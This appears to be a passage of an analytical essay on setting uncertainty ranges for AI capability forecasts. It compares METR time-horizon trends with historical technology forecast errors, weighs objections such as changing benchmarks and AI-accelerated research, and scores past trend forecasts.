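Three prominent AI forecasts get their widths in other ways. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR randomly altered its data 10,000 times and used the spread of the resulting dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra used her own judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates how automating AI research would speed up AI progress. Its latest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

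None of these methods has a long record of checked forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few AI forecasts have come due for anyone to check whether the ranges were wide enough. They also note that experts' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

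### The case for the historical width

AI performance data don't go back far enough to show how large the errors in trend forecasts become over several years. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested trend forecasts of the METR time horizon, but the earliest started in January 2024 and none reached more than a year ahead. Anyone forecasting further ahead has to use error sizes from other fields or guess.

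METR's range, computed from 10,000 altered datasets, also leaves out future changes in the trend and uncertainty about whether its tasks resemble real work. METR notes that these two account for most of its uncertainty. When METR fitted only the data from 2024 and 2025, the projected date for a time horizon of one month moved about two and a half years earlier. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts covered periods when trends changed, so their errors include the effects of such changes.

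The database already includes computer hardware, and transistors, memory chips and hard disks are among its fastest-improving technologies. AI developers train their models on later generations of those chips. This gives useful but limited support for applying the database's forecast errors to AI, because chips are only one input to AI and the METR time horizon has risen at least twice as fast as any of those three technologies.

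The argument can hold even if AI is unlike beer or polystyrene, as long as forecast errors for AI are about as large as for those technologies once the forecaster has allowed for volatility. There are four main reasons to doubt that they are.

### Tests that change

The database mostly records cost per unit, and a kilogram of aluminium was the same thing in 1950 and 1970, but AI tests change every few months. METR introduced a larger task suite in January 2026 and added longer tasks in November. In between, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

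A new version of a test can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the level. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Seven of them had scores on both the first and second versions of METR's suite. Costa plotted the new scores against the old on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every score by the same factor. At 1.206, a tenfold rise on the old version becomes a sixteenfold rise on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two records would see progress speed up by a fifth when only the test had changed.

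A more basic objection in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) is that no AI measure has units that always represent the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Whether AI is speeding up or slowing down therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

The change of version is manageable. With data on six yearly changes, the historical formula already includes a standard error of about 20% in the improvement rate if volatility follows Farmer and Lafond's power law, and about 32% if it follows their straight line. An extra error of 20% is a reason to widen the range, not to discard the formula. Some of the cost records have a similar flaw, such as the one for television sets, which improved while their costs were being tracked.

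Lewis's objection is harder to answer. If the milestone is a test score, relabelling the axis changes the forecast, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another, even though the date on which a model reaches that score stays the same. Past costs can't show how much error the choice of scale adds, since Farmer and Lafond put every technology on the same logarithmic scale.

### Inputs that may grow more slowly

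Costa cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every six months. Few technologies in the database can have had inputs that grew so fast, and this growth must eventually slow because of its cost.

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a more specific reason. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it became a large part. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's update still showed task length doubling every 3.6 months.

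The historical width allows for a large slowdown. Suppose the METR time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and then every fourteen months. After five years it will be about one-sixth of the trend forecast, a miss of 0.8 standard deviations under the power law and 0.5 under the straight line. Even if progress stopped after the second year, the miss would be only 1.6 standard deviations under the power law. Slower growth is a good reason to move the central date later, but it does not show that the range is too narrow.

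### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate as about twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

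EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index but had no decisive evidence that AI caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One reply is that older technologies also helped to build their successors. Engineers design chips on computers, and Nagy and colleagues found that information technology accelerated over the long run. But that acceleration was gradual, and the historical width is a poor guide to a fast one. If the pace of the seven-month trend doubled for two years, the trend forecast would miss by 2.1 standard deviations under the power law and 1.3 under the straight line.

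Some forecasters have suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the trend forecast's error would grow quickly. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next takes 6.3 and the one after that 5.7, and infinitely many doublings would take 70 months in total. After three years, the trend forecast would be too low by 0.8 standard deviations under the power law, an unremarkable error. After five years, it would be too low by 3.1 standard deviations.

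METR argued in a 2025 paper that AI time horizons must eventually grow faster than steady doubling. A system that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its METR time horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But this depends on defining the time horizon as the longest task a model can do as well as a person. If it were the longest task a model can do at all, it could keep doubling steadily forever.

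If progress slows, it can fall short of the trend forecast by at most the amount of progress forecast, but if it accelerates, it can exceed the forecast by any amount. This objection is therefore the strongest one against using the historical width, and it applies only to the early side of the range.

### Milestones off the curve

The last objection is that an AI milestone such as automating a job may not correspond to any level of the measured curve. METR expects the time horizons of AI models to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, because AI's abilities relative to people's differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer criteria for success.

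*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extended from METR's chart with data on the work that AI models do inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as high as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as high as the figure for Google. The gap was growing, and by September 2026 the extended chart implied tasks of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. Naam considers the objections that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead.

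Other tests also support this. For its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

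These findings are a serious problem for AI milestone forecasts, and equally so for those with narrow ranges or those from causal models. Solar forecasters have a milder version of this problem when they convert module prices into the cost of rooftop electricity. They have to estimate the gap separately, and AI forecasters can do the same. If the trend is steady, a constant gap delays the milestone by a fixed amount of time, but a growing gap could delay it indefinitely, and no error distribution for the trend itself can include that delay.

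### Acceleration in AI's own record

The best test of different trend shapes on AI data is Epoch AI's. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures: its own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of the 50% METR time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. In each hindcast, Epoch AI fitted the curves to data up to a cutoff date and compared their predictions with the results of later models. It moved the cutoff forward one observation at a time and judged the curves mainly on their errors up to six months ahead.

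Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

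A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the winning description, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. The obvious choice was to continue the old trend, which proved too slow. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. A forecast of threefold growth would be too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year of tenfold growth. That error is 2.1 standard deviations using the power law and 1.3 using the straight line.

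So AI's short record already contains a trend break, meaning a jump together with a change of rate, and Grace found such breaks in older technologies too. This is evidence against any range that assumes the current trend will continue unchanged. It is less clear evidence for the historical width, since a break of this size would be fairly unusual under the power law. Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train models directly on the results.

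### A curve that levels off

Using METR's data, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, instead of an exponential to the 15 leading models up to November 2025. They put its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year peaks, at 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the work in 2026 as a position paper, which also calls for more rigorous methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

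A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which for that curve is June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The halfway point is therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, at 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). By November 2026, the best models had reached about 40 hours.

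The good fit was misleading partly because of the units. A squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. A forecast for GPT-2 that was wrong by a factor of 50 would be off by less than two minutes, while a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the times, so the same percentage error counts equally for both models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are not directly comparable and that they did not test theirs on later data. METR had avoided the sigmoid because, before a slowdown is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

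Their second model treats an AI model's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, each starting its rise after the one before, grows exponentially until the final one flattens. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs and would end when they stopped. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The METR time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so either the second date was too early or something else is now driving the growth.

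Scott Alexander responds to such predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He argues that every exponential must flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it. A forecaster who knows nothing about the cause of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under the distribution he assumes, the chance that a trend of age a ends within s years is s/(a + s). Alexander dates the start of the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

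The result depends on when the trend started. Alexander's rule uses the time since the trend last changed shape, which by Epoch AI's analysis was in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That makes the trend a little over two years old and gives it a nearly 50% chance of changing again within two years. The next change could be another acceleration.

Alexander's rule gives the chance of a change but not its size, so a forecaster can add it to an error distribution but not use it in place of one. Suppose the seven-month trend has a 22% chance of stopping at some random moment in the next two years. Adding that chance lowers the average outcome of a two-year forecast by about three months of progress. It widens the power-law range by only about 13%, because the historical errors already make that range wide.

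### Scoring METR's 2025 trend

When METR published its original trend in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a METR time horizon of about one hour. The table extends the trend's seven-month doubling from that point and compares it with METR's later measurements. The last two columns divide each miss, in natural logarithms, by the standard deviation from the historical formula with a six-year estimation window. That standard deviation uses the plain random walk for the first year, where the formula with shock persistence fails, and a persistence of 0.63 after that.

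| Model | Date | Trend forecast (hours) | Measured (hours) | Miss factor | Standard deviations, power law | Standard deviations, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
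| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Best models in METR's update | November 2026 | 7.9 | 40 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The trend was too low every time. The straight line's width is ample, since no miss exceeds 1.4 standard deviations. The power law's width is a little narrow, since the miss for Opus 4.6 falls just outside a 95% range. But that measurement was very uncertain, and at the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the miss would be only 0.9 standard deviations.

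The narrower widths did much worse. A volatility of 0.36 would reproduce the 14-month range fitted to METR's data alone. With that volatility, the last two misses are 3.6 and 2.6 standard deviations.

The trend predicted a METR time horizon of 40 hours in April 2028, about 16 months later than it happened. In March 2025, a forecast using the historical widths would have given a 5% (power law) or 16% (straight line) chance of reaching 40 hours by November 2026. A forecast using the narrow width would have given a chance of about 0.5%.

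The evidence from these seven rows is closer to that of one forecast than seven, because the misses all belong to one path and each row inherits the errors of the rows above it. Some of the later miss also comes from changes in the test. If the first two versions of METR's suite agree at one hour, Costa's slope accounts for about a third of the miss for Opus 4.6. The score is enough to show that the narrow range was probably too narrow, but not whether the power law or the straight line is better, and the two differ a great deal at longer forecast horizons.

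### Four policies for setting the width

To compare the consequences on one milestone, suppose the best models had a METR time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. The central forecast for reaching one working month, or 167 hours, is then about seven months later, in July 2027. The table shows the range that should contain the date 80% of the time, again with a six-year window.

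| Source of the width | Volatility | Months after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own data | 0.36 | 6 to 10 |
| Equal blend of METR's data and the power law | 0.71 | 4 to 13 |
| Historical, power law | 0.93 | 4 to 16 |
| Historical, straight line | 1.78 | 2 to 43 |

**Adopting the historical width** is simple, and other people can check it. It would have worked much better over the past two years than using METR's own data. Its main weakness, shown in the bottom two rows, is that AI now improves nearly three times as fast as anything in the database, so the forecaster has to extrapolate one of the two fitted lines. The choice of line changes the late end of the range from 16 months to 43. The range can also be too wide for the next few months, because developers may already have trained the models that will set the next record.

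A forecaster can **treat the historical width as a minimum** and add uncertainty for whatever the database leaves out, such as a change of test, an acceleration that feeds on itself, or a gap between the curve and the real milestone. Some of these additions are small. METR's usual error bars, a factor of two either way, widen the power-law range by about 10%. The gap between tests and real work can matter more than everything else combined. This policy guards best against overconfidence, but it rules out a narrower range even when there is good evidence for one. Transistors were much easier to forecast than other technologies that improved at the same rate, and AI could be too.

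**Blend it with AI's own errors.** A standard way to combine the two is to average the squares of the volatilities, with weights that reflect how much evidence stands behind each:

K² = (w × K_history² + (m − 1) × K_AI²) / (w + m − 1)

m is the number of yearly changes in the AI record, and w is the number of years of AI data that the historical estimate is worth. With m = 6 and w = 5, the AI record and the historical estimate get equal weight, which gives the 0.71 in the table. As the AI record grows, the historical estimate counts for less. This is a drawback because AI's measured volatility so far comes from a short and fairly calm period. Costa found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit came from one METR programme, so errors in METR's methods could affect most of the data at once. A sensible forecaster would keep w fairly high until the record includes more bad years.

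Instead of relying on past technologies, forecasters could set the width with a causal model of computing power, algorithms and research labour. Unlike a trend line, such a model can represent a shortage of chips or a feedback loop. But its range includes only the uncertainties its builders thought of, as with the ten oil-price models in Draper's example.

Causal forecasts of AI have already moved a long way. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The new evidence may have justified such a large shift, but the shift suggests that the earlier ranges should have been wide.

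Outsiders also have little data to check such a model. Of the 62 systems that Costa examined, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers had disclosed too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026.

Uncertainty in a single input can produce a wide range of dates. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. A tenfold rise in the METR time horizon that takes 23 months at the old pace would take 18 months with a 1.3-times speed-up and 8 months with a 3-times speed-up, before allowing for error in the rest of the model. A causal model is therefore more useful for moving the central date, or for giving weight to an acceleration, than for justifying a range narrower than the historical one.
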